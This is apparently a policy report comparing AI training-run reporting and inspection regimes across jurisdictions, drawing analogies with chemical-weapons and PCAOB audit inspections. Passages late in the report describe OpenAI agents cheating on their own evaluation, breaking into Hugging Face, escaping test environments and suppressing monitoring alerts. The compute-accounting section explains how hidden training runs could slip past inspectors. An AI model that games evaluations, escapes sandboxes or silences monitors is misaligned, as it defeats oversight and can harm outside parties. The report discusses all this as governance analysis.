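The first inspections covered two firms, which audited 40%, by value, of the American-listed companies that mainland Chinese and Hong Kong firms audit. In May 2023 the PCAOB expected its inspections to cover firms auditing 99% by the end of that year.

The board then fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million in November 2023. In July 2025 it permanently barred the Hong Kong firm Centurion ZD over its audit work for the coffee chain Luckin Coffee and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025). The board's inspection reports dated 22 December 2025 include reports on Da Hua, a mainland firm, and BDO in Hong Kong. That month, the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* listed no active finding of blocked access.

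Access appears to have continued into 2026. *Foreign Private Issuers in 2026* (Zepralka, Walsh and Zaefen, 2026), a legal review from June, treats the lack of inspection rights as a problem that ended in 2022, although it describes continuing American concern about Chinese companies' disclosures. The board gave its enforcement division a separate International Unit in November 2026, according to *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026).

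The value of access also depends on the inspectorate. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* reports that the PCAOB completed 37 enforcement actions in 2025, 27% fewer than the year before, and that members of Congress had proposed abolishing it. In September 2026, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* questioned a sudden improvement in the largest American firms' results. If the board has become more lenient, its inspections of Chinese auditors may not be thorough, even though it has access to them.

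The threat of removing Chinese companies from American exchanges could also weaken if they stop coming to New York for money. Kroll's *China Transactions Insights* (2026) counted 245 China-based companies listed in the United States in spring 2026, so Beijing still had plenty to lose. But only three Chinese companies had joined the two main American exchanges that year by September, the fewest in 20 years, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸企赴美上市 降到冰點* (2026), a report from a Taiwanese news site. It attributes the drop to tighter approval in China and higher American listing requirements, including a new Nasdaq rule that Chinese companies must raise at least $25 million.

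### Would any of this have worked in 1999?

The nuclear offers worked because the objecting countries wanted reassurance and had not yet signed the treaty. By 1999 the Europeans had joined the chemical treaty, and their inspections were under way. American companies could perhaps have invited inspectors to a few plants while Washington finished its regulations, since some had hosted trial inspections before. That might have softened the complaint about competition, and it would have depended more on the companies' consent than on a new law. But a few voluntary visits would not have given the OPCW a list of American plants.

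Port control works because the ship comes to the inspector and brings most of the evidence with it. Chemical plants stay where they are, so a customs officer in Rotterdam who tested a drum of American solvent would learn almost nothing about what else the factory could make. The auditors' work papers were also out of American inspectors' reach, in China, so control of the American market was not enough by itself. The United States had to use that control to get the Chinese government's cooperation.

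That kind of pressure requires a market that the other side badly wants to enter and can't easily replace. It also helps if the penalty has a fixed date and the other side's government can remove the obstacle. The United States could threaten Chinese companies in 2020 because it controlled access to the market they needed. In 1999 the European Union could in principle have refused American chemicals until Washington declared its plants, but the United States, which was late, also had the most market power. It was the larger chemical producer and an important customer for European companies, so a trade dispute would have been expensive for both sides.

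## 2023 to 2026: AI reporting rules start at different dates

The United States, which had declared its chemical plants nearly three years late, was the first country to require reports on AI training runs above a set amount of compute. It introduced the requirement in October 2023 and dropped it in January 2025, about six months before the European Union's began.

### An American rule that lasted fifteen months

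President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or intended to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note in *Beyond FLOPs*. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their safety tests.

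In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed turning this into a quarterly report. The bureau had written the 1999 chemical reporting rule under an older name. A company would tell the bureau if it had begun a training run above 10^26 FLOP or planned one within six months. The bureau would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies.

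The proposal also covered owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size running at 40% of its peak speed takes about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. The bureau could have compared its list of clusters with its list of training runs and asked why a large cluster had run for months without a declared training run. The later laws in Europe and the American states do not cover cluster owners in this way.

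The department never finished the rule. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Congress had never voted on the reporting duty, so Trump could end it without a vote.

The US federal government still uses compute thresholds for other purposes. Since 2 January 2025, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, American investors have had to notify the Treasury of certain deals with Chinese companies whose AI systems took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. The government can therefore learn of a fairly small Chinese model through an American investor, but no federal rule requires a report on an American model trained with a thousand times as much compute.

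### A year of European duties without enforcement

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, including the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes in a comparison of AI laws updated on 28 July 2026 that the AI Office can exempt a model above that threshold or include one below it.

The Commission's power to enforce these duties began a year later, on 2 August 2026. During that year, developers had to notify the Commission and keep records, but the Commission could not compel answers or fine anyone. EUbusiness reports that the AI Office meant to spend the year helping developers comply.

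Under Article 111 of the Act, developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, so the later deadline applies to it even though its training used about four times the threshold. The delay matters more for models that anyone can download and keep using than for chatbots, which developers replace every few months.

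The Digital Omnibus, a revision of the Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones duties for other kinds of AI system but leaves these dates unchanged. While the revision was still being negotiated, Lawfare pointed out that it did not directly affect the powers over model developers.

### China, South Korea and Britain

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, before the United States had a filing rule, but they set no compute threshold. They require a company that offers the Chinese public a service capable of influencing public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Regulators can inspect the service and require the company to explain its training data. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in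 China, so a laboratory could train a very large model for its own use without filing anything under them.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A company whose system meets the 10^26 FLOP threshold and other conditions in the act's implementing decree must assess and manage the system's risks and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents and send officials into the company's offices.

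That inspection power is strong on paper, but the ministry promised to impose no fines for at least the first year and to investigate during that time only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths. The largest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a small sum for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

Britain has no statute that requires developers to report training runs. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models, often before release, but only when the developers agree.

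### California, New York and Illinois

With the federal rule gone, states passed their own. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Most of its duties apply only to developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

These large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model. Every three months they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. A developer that doesn't follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

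California could still change its threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that the state's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect that same day and, according to METR's comparison, uses the same test as California. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe an earlier version, which covered models above 10^26 FLOP whose compute cost more than $100 million, as well as models trained on the outputs of such a model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it along Californian lines. A model trained on another model's outputs now counts only if it passes 10^26 FLOP itself.

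Illinois's SB 315 also uses California's test. From 1 January 2027, a large developer must have a disclosure statement on file with the state to operate a frontier model there, and operating without one can cost $1,000 a day. From 1 January 2028, it must also hire an independent auditor every year. According to METR, the auditor checks whether the developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe.

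*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks and follow them. The table shows much less agreement on letting an authority check them.

| Jurisdiction | Compute threshold | Trigger | What the developer reports | To whom | Power to inspect | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (2023 order) | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for biological data | Training or planning to train | Training plans, security, test results | Commerce Department | No power to test models | 30 October 2023; revoked 20 January 2025 |
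| European Union | 10^25 FLOP | Crossing the threshold, or learning that the model will, if it is meant for the EU market | Notification within two weeks; safety documents; serious incidents | AI Office | Binding demands for information; tests of models | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026; older models 2 August 2027 |
| China | None | Offering the public a service that could influence opinion | Security assessment; algorithm details | Cyberspace Administration | Inspection of services; questions about training data | 15 August 2023 |
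| South Korea | 10^26 FLOP, with other conditions | Providing a system that meets the conditions | Results of risk assessment and management | Ministry of Science and ICT | Demands for documents; visits to offices | 22 January 2026; no fines for at least a year |
| California | 10^26 FLOP; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Starting to train | Framework and model reports; quarterly summaries on internal use; incidents, usually within 15 days | The public; Office of Emergency Services | No power to test models | 1 January 2026 |
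| New York | As California | As California | As California, with incidents within 72 hours | The public; Department of Financial Services | No power to test models | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | As California | As California | As New York, plus a disclosure statement and audit reports | The public; Emergency Management Agency; Attorney General | Yearly audit by a private firm | 1 January 2027; audits 1 January 2028 |
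| Britain | No statute | None | Nothing by law | AI Security Institute, by agreement | Tests by agreement | None |

### Two models under the same rules

Suppose a large American company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of its training compute is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the company plans to sell the model in Europe, it must notify the Commission. It can't wait until the run passes 10^25 FLOP, about 42% of the way through, after 8.3 trillion tokens, because it can calculate the run's total compute before training starts. The AI Office can demand documents about the model and test it.

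The model's training compute is less than a quarter of the threshold in California, New York, Illinois and South Korea, so none of their duties for frontier models apply. The company could train a model with up to about 833 billion parameters on the same text before those duties applied. Biden's order would not have required a report either. China would require a filing if the company opened the service to the Chinese public, as it would for a much smaller model.

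A second model, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, is above every threshold in the table. Its developer has to notify the European Commission when it plans the run. California's duties apply once the run starts, and New York's and Illinois's will follow in January 2027. South Korea's would also apply if the system met the decree's other conditions.

If the developer keeps this second model out of Europe and South Korea, it still has to report to California, but no foreign regulator can demand to test the model. The company with the smaller model has to accept both reporting and inspection once it sells in Europe. A start-up with less than $500 million in annual revenue could train the larger model and avoid most of California's duties, though it would still have to report serious incidents.

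### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in Europe. An article on the legal site Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, posted about the requests on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), and the later date may come from her post.

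Mondaq describes two groups of requests. One group went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety and security, including protection against theft and misuse, testing by outside experts, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. According to Borak, the recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia.

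The Commission did not publish a list. In October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some developers received no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them in the preceding months. In the chemical case, the countries that cooperated early received the most visits, but here early cooperation could spare a company a formal request, which gives developers a reason to come forward. However, outsiders can't tell how closely the Office questioned the companies that received no request in private.

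The recipients answered, and the Office was still studying their replies in November. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission lacked an overall picture. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. It had learned of some from the press, and Virkkunen said the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

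Under a broad definition that counts binding demands for documents as inspections, OpenAI, Anthropic and the other recipients have now been inspected. But by early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a compulsory test of any model. It was still building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

### Can a developer ignore a "simple" request?

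The first letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, the company must reply.

Mondaq describes the same distinction in the AI Act, but for AI systems, the finished products built on models. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported that a draft of the revision excused companies from answering the Office in some circumstances and also dealt with the Office's powers over certain AI systems.

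Requests about models come under Article 91, which does not make this distinction. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a model developer that fails to comply with such a request or answers it incorrectly, so the developer has to answer whatever the letter is called. Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen had likewise said that information requests and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August.

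The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million for not answering a letter from the Commission. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU.

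The Office's right to enter buildings is narrower. According to Mondaq, the Office can inspect premises when it investigates an AI system that it alone supervises, such as a chatbot built by the company that made the underlying model. For the model itself, the Act provides for technical access and documents, but not for on-site inspections like those the OPCW carries out at factories. This may be a small loss for software, since an evaluator with good access can test a model from anywhere. But an inspector on site might notice computers or internal models that the developer had left out of its answers.

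### Forty people for AI safety

In June 2026 Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The unit probably accounts for most of the 40.

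AP reported on the eve of enforcement that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all of them worked on safety, the Office would have 78 safety staff. Lawfare cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

With more than 30 companies to question, 40 specialists would amount to little more than one per company, and they would also have to prepare model evaluations and read incident reports. The OPCW had about 200 inspectors in 1999 and could at least schedule their work in advance.

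The Office has sources of information besides what developers tell it. Mätzler notes that it has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaints tool, and a reporting channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. An employee could use the whistleblower tool to report a large model that the developer had never notified to the Office. The OPCW has no such other source for most organic chemical plants.

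### Washington gets access without a reporting law

The federal government has also examined new models in 2026, though no law requires developers to show them. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

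Agencies use secret tests to measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". Training compute plays no part in this process. The order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the framework would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the criteria were too narrow. Earlier testing agreements also left gaps. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give a federal standards agency access to major new models, but not every leading developer was included.

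On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different power and sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person anywhere could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the government never published the letter. A second letter on 26 June restored access for certain trusted partners. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

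Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. OpenAI released the model widely after officials gave approval in July.

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, argues in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. He argues that OpenAI agreed because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank persistently criticizes Trump, but the order of events supports the argument. Conner concedes that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts the case for reviewing such models before release and objects mainly to the lack of published thresholds and deadlines.

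As with the threat to delist Chinese companies, the government used control of a market to obtain cooperation. But the auditing law specified which inspections would satisfy it and when the penalty would apply, while the AI framework, which officials reportedly finished in August, remained secret. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, Washington and the AI Office could make opposite demands of an American developer.

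An export control can keep a model away from foreign users, but it doesn't require a developer to report a training run or let officials test the model. Companies that cooperate do so partly because they fear what else the government might do, which depends on how each administration uses its powers.

In September six companies also signed a White House accord promising internal controls and outside auditors. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and notes that the accord created no new legal requirements. The companies later agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors will work for the companies, so the accord does not give any authority the power to inspect.

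### Three bills in Congress

Congress could give federal inspection a legal basis, and by 4 December 2026 it had three serious proposals to consider. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

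The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The original version would have made developers publish information about their models, report incidents and accept review by independent organisations (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). It would also have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Trahan's revised version contains no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

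Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent organisations to do the checking.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. It is also the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

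Most of the SAFE Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, but the power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately. If Congress had passed the act on the day Hashim and colleagues wrote their paper, routine inspections would have begun in June 2028. Eighteen months is about half the time the United States took to make its chemical declaration, but AI developers can train several generations of models in that time.

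### Models that no authority can inspect yet

The largest gap is for models that a developer uses only internally. The AI Act excludes research models and prototypes, but according to METR, its safety duties do cover a model that the developer intends to release in the EU. A recital of the Act also treats a model as being on the market if the company needs it to provide a service to others. A model that only helps the company's own researchers write code or run experiments can therefore remain outside the Act, however large it is.

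California comes closest to covering such models, because its duties begin with training and it receives the quarterly summaries on internal use. But the developer writes those summaries, and SB 53 gives the state no power to test the models they describe. New York and Illinois will add reports in January 2027. In Illinois, private auditors chosen by the developer will check procedures from 2028.

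Internal use of AI models can cause serious incidents. Stan reports that the OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an internal test, while trying to cheat on their own evaluation. The AI Office can ask OpenAI about that incident because the company sells models in Europe. It would have much weaker grounds to ask a developer with no European business about a similar incident.

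Some developers escape inspection even for models they sell. An American company that trains a model with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and sells it only in the United States is below the state thresholds and outside the European market. A British company that sells only in Britain can refuse the AI Security Institute's tests, however large its model is. A Chinese developer that supplies only other businesses may not have to file under the generative AI measures, although the Chinese government has many other ways to inspect a company.

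In other cases the authority has the power but may struggle to use it. The AI Office can require a Chinese developer whose model Europeans download to answer its questions. If the developer doesn't answer, the Commission can fine it and restrict the model in the EU, but it can't recall the copies people already have. It may also have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no staff or property in Europe.

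## 2025 and 2026: what uneven AI reporting does to fairness and verification

Governments complained about unequal chemical inspection in 1999. In AI, the first to report are companies, so an uneven start burdens them directly.

### What a developer can lose by reporting

Suppose two developers train similar models and compete for customers in Brazil. One also sells in the EU, so it notifies the AI Office, documents its safety tests and answers the Office's questions. The other doesn't sell in the EU, has its offices in a country without a reporting law, and does none of this. The first company uses staff time on reporting that its competitor can put into the product. The people who can explain a model's dangerous capabilities to a regulator are probably also people the company would rather have working on the next model.

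The first company also gives away information. The authority learns the size and sometimes the planned timing of its training runs, which any competitor would like to know. Writing about monitoring between rival states, Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that even a series of summary figures may reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments. Whoever keeps the figures can analyse them again later with better AI. Testing adds another risk, because a thief could misuse a regulator's access to a model. When OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May 2026, a journalist asked how the Commission would protect it. A spokesman gave no specifics, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

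A company's disclosures can also end up in court. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of testing models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, then described the break-in as one of 80 known incidents.

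The lawsuit also cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The state would have had much less to cite against a competitor that had the same record but had not disclosed it.

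Still, the lawsuit doesn't show that disclosing less is safer. OpenAI may have disclosed the 80 cases in response to the state's October subpoena, and a company that published less might have received one too. The state also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, so publishing less would have been risky too. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted one violation per incident, each of the two OpenAI entities in the case would owe about $200,000. But a court could count differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

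### What compliance costs

The direct cost of compliance seems small compared with the cost of training. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the compliance cost for a European Parliament draft that was stricter than the other versions then under negotiation. For the smallest model, it assumed the developer would need five extra full-time staff for three months, at San Francisco salaries. It then added the costs of an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. The compliance figures below are the sums of those items.

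| Training compute | Cost of compliance | Total investment in the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €0.82 million | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €0.98 million | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1.41 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, counted the full price of the chips as part of the investment in each model. This made compliance look like a smaller share of the investment, because developers normally use the same chips for later models too. If a developer counted only a tenth of the hardware price toward the 10^25 FLOP model, compliance would take about 1.6% of the investment, which is four times the published share but still hardly enough to decide whether to train a model. Compliance takes a larger share of smaller developers' investment, because from the top row to the bottom the cost of compliance rises by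 about 70% while the investment rises more than thirtyfold.

The US government also gave a low estimate for its own proposal. In the Federal Register (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that companies would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on quarterly reports about training runs and computing clusters. It expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies, and split among 15, the total is about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's work. An agency proposing a rule has a reason to estimate low, and the estimate covered only the time needed to answer the bureau's survey.

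*How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* cites a 2024 estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office that compliance costs roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year for a "high-risk" AI system, the Act's term for products in sensitive uses such as screening job applicants. That estimate does not cover the rules for model developers. Brundage looked at those rules in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and thought big companies could meet most of the heaviest requirements.

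### Products that reached Europe late

A delayed release can harm a developer far more than paperwork does. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for Britain. The longest delay for a model ranked as the most capable at the time was for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, whose web version reached the EU 71 days late.

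The researchers found 68 cases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. They relied on public sources, and a company may publicly blame a regulator rather than admit that a product wasn't ready. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially for models that handle images, sound or video. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything.

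That is weak evidence that the Act is harmless, because the data cover only ten months of its duties for general-purpose models and none of the period since the Commission could enforce them. It is still some evidence, because in the first five months of 2026, when developers already had to notify the AI Office, no publicly released model reached Europe late. In those months Europeans had more trouble getting models that American companies released only to selected partners.

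The App Association, a trade group, commissioned surveys of more than 1,000 small technology firms in the EU, Britain and the United States. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* reports that a third of the European developers had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules, and 60% had not. Data handling and safety checks were the main causes. The surveys are weak evidence of how a compute threshold affects firms, because a small firm is very unlikely to spend €234 million on training a model.

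Neither the release data nor the surveys measured whether developers moved training runs or offices to avoid reporting. The AI Act gives them little reason to, because its duties for models apply to any model sold in the EU, wherever it was trained. A developer that moved a training run from France to Texas would still have to notify the AI Office if it meant to sell the model in the EU. A law that applied wherever the chips were would give developers a stronger reason to leave. Developers also have little to move out of Europe, which hosts only about 5% of the world's AI computing, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*.

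### What early reporters get in return

Harack argues in *AI Verification* (2026) that customers and governments will trust a developer more if outsiders keep checking its models. Better technology could also reduce the risk to trade secrets. Harack describes a trial in which Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data that none of them had to reveal. Harack thinks this method is probably good enough for commercial models but might not withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

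Companies that volunteered access early have so far gained limited relief from regulators' demands. In May a Commission spokesman publicly praised OpenAI's offer of access and contrasted it with the talks with Anthropic, which were moving more slowly after four or five meetings. The Commission still sent each company a binding request for information, and in November it sent both more questions.

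Companies that take part early can also influence the rules. The code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, came out of a process with many participants (interface, *The GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral signed it, while Meta refused and X accepted only the safety chapter. Meta is still bound by the Act and subject to inspection.

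European law also covers foreign sellers, as the AI Office's requests to Chinese companies showed, so a European developer doesn't face less regulated competitors in its home market. This is the best answer to the complaint, but it doesn't apply to the developer in the Brazilian example, whose competitor never sells in Europe.

Inspection is deliberately uneven even among companies that sell in Europe. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Virkkunen as saying that the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate its few staff on the most capable developers. The ten companies have less reason to complain than European chemical makers had in 1999, because the Office chose them for the power of their models. They would have more reason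 if an equally capable developer escaped inspection only because its country had passed no law.

Staff time is therefore a minor complaint for a large developer. Exposed secrets and lawsuits are more serious concerns, and nobody in these cases has estimated their cost. Developers that report honestly also have reason to fear a competitor that reports falsely, which is why Harack argues that a level playing field depends on verification.

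### How compute accounting works

An inspector who doubts a developer's report can calculate the most compute that the whole data centre could have performed, using the same multiplication that gives the compute of one training run from its hardware. The inspector then subtracts the reported work they have confirmed. If the remainder is too small for a run above the threshold, the data centre can't have hidden one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this compute accounting, and describes its aim as showing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

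A data centre with 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, can perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% of peak speed. If the inspector confirms 85% of the chips' time, the remaining 15% is enough for about 2.3 × 10^25 operations. That rules out a hidden run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California, but not one of 10^25, the threshold in the EU. To rule out the smaller run, the inspector would have to confirm almost 94% of the chips' time.

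Even that might not be enough, because whoever hides a run could also make it more efficient. If the chips reached 60% of peak speed during the unconfirmed time, they could perform 3.5 × 10^25 operations. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable efficiency among the unsolved technical problems.

Small amounts of unexplained compute also add up across sites. Ten data centres could each have 9 × 10^24 operations unexplained and pass the European test, but together that would be enough for a run of 9 × 10^25. Developers can increasingly spread training over several sites, so Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors facing a determined government might have to monitor even fairly small ones.

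Confirming what the chips did is harder than counting them. Inspectors can repeat a sample of the reported work in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. Another method uses power and network readings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but in conditions where nobody tried to hide the training. Researchers have not systematically tested such software against someone who disguises a training run as other work.

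Authorities don't yet do any of this routinely. Ansari notes that the EU, Britain and the revoked American order all relied on developers' own compute figures, without an independent technical check. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that researchers and campaigners asked EU leaders in November 2026 to build the capacity to verify those figures. The AI Office would find this especially hard, because nearly all the chips are outside Europe.

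### Sixty units reported, forty missing

Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing a year, each enough for one training run above the reporting threshold, and each country's law covers the chips on its territory. Jurisdictions whose reporting rules start late hold 40 units. The others report fully and honestly, and inspectors confirm that 20 of their 60 units went into large training runs and 40 into other work, such as answering users' questions.

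Inspectors then know who trained the large models in the reporting countries, and that nobody there hid another one. They also know that large training runs worldwide used at least 20 units. The total could be as high as 60 if the late jurisdictions used their chips for nothing else. A single run in those jurisdictions could have used 40 units, twice the total for all reported runs.

A developer that wants to avoid inspection has a reason to train in a late jurisdiction, so the share of computing used for large runs may be much higher there than the one third in the reporting countries. Applying one third to the missing 40 units would give about 13 units, for a world total of 33, but that total may be too low.

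Hiring more inspectors for the 60 units wouldn't narrow the range. If a late jurisdiction with 15 units passed its law and showed that it had used those units only for other work, the maximum would fall from 60 to 45. The calculation also relies on the count of 100, so if smugglers had taken chips for another ten units, the true maximum would be ten higher.

An honest report also doesn't establish that the company is using no other chips. The company might rent more in a jurisdiction where reporting starts later, and a law that covers only domestic chips would not require it to report them. A law that covers the company wherever it trains would require it to do so, but the authority would have little evidence beyond the company's word.

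### The riskiest runs may be elsewhere

Inspectors who cover 60% of the world's AI computing may reach a smaller share of its most dangerous training runs. Suppose ten runs are especially dangerous. If their developers choose locations the way other developers do, inspectors in the reporting countries can reach six of them. If some developers move to avoid inspection and seven of the runs take place in jurisdictions where reporting starts later, inspectors can reach only three, even though they still cover 60% of the computing.

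Some dangerous work also falls below the thresholds. When the American government proposed its quarterly reports, Omaar (2024) objected in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that a compute threshold might miss high-performing models while burdening open-source projects. Daley adds that a finished model can gain new abilities without another training run if its users use more computing power for each answer.

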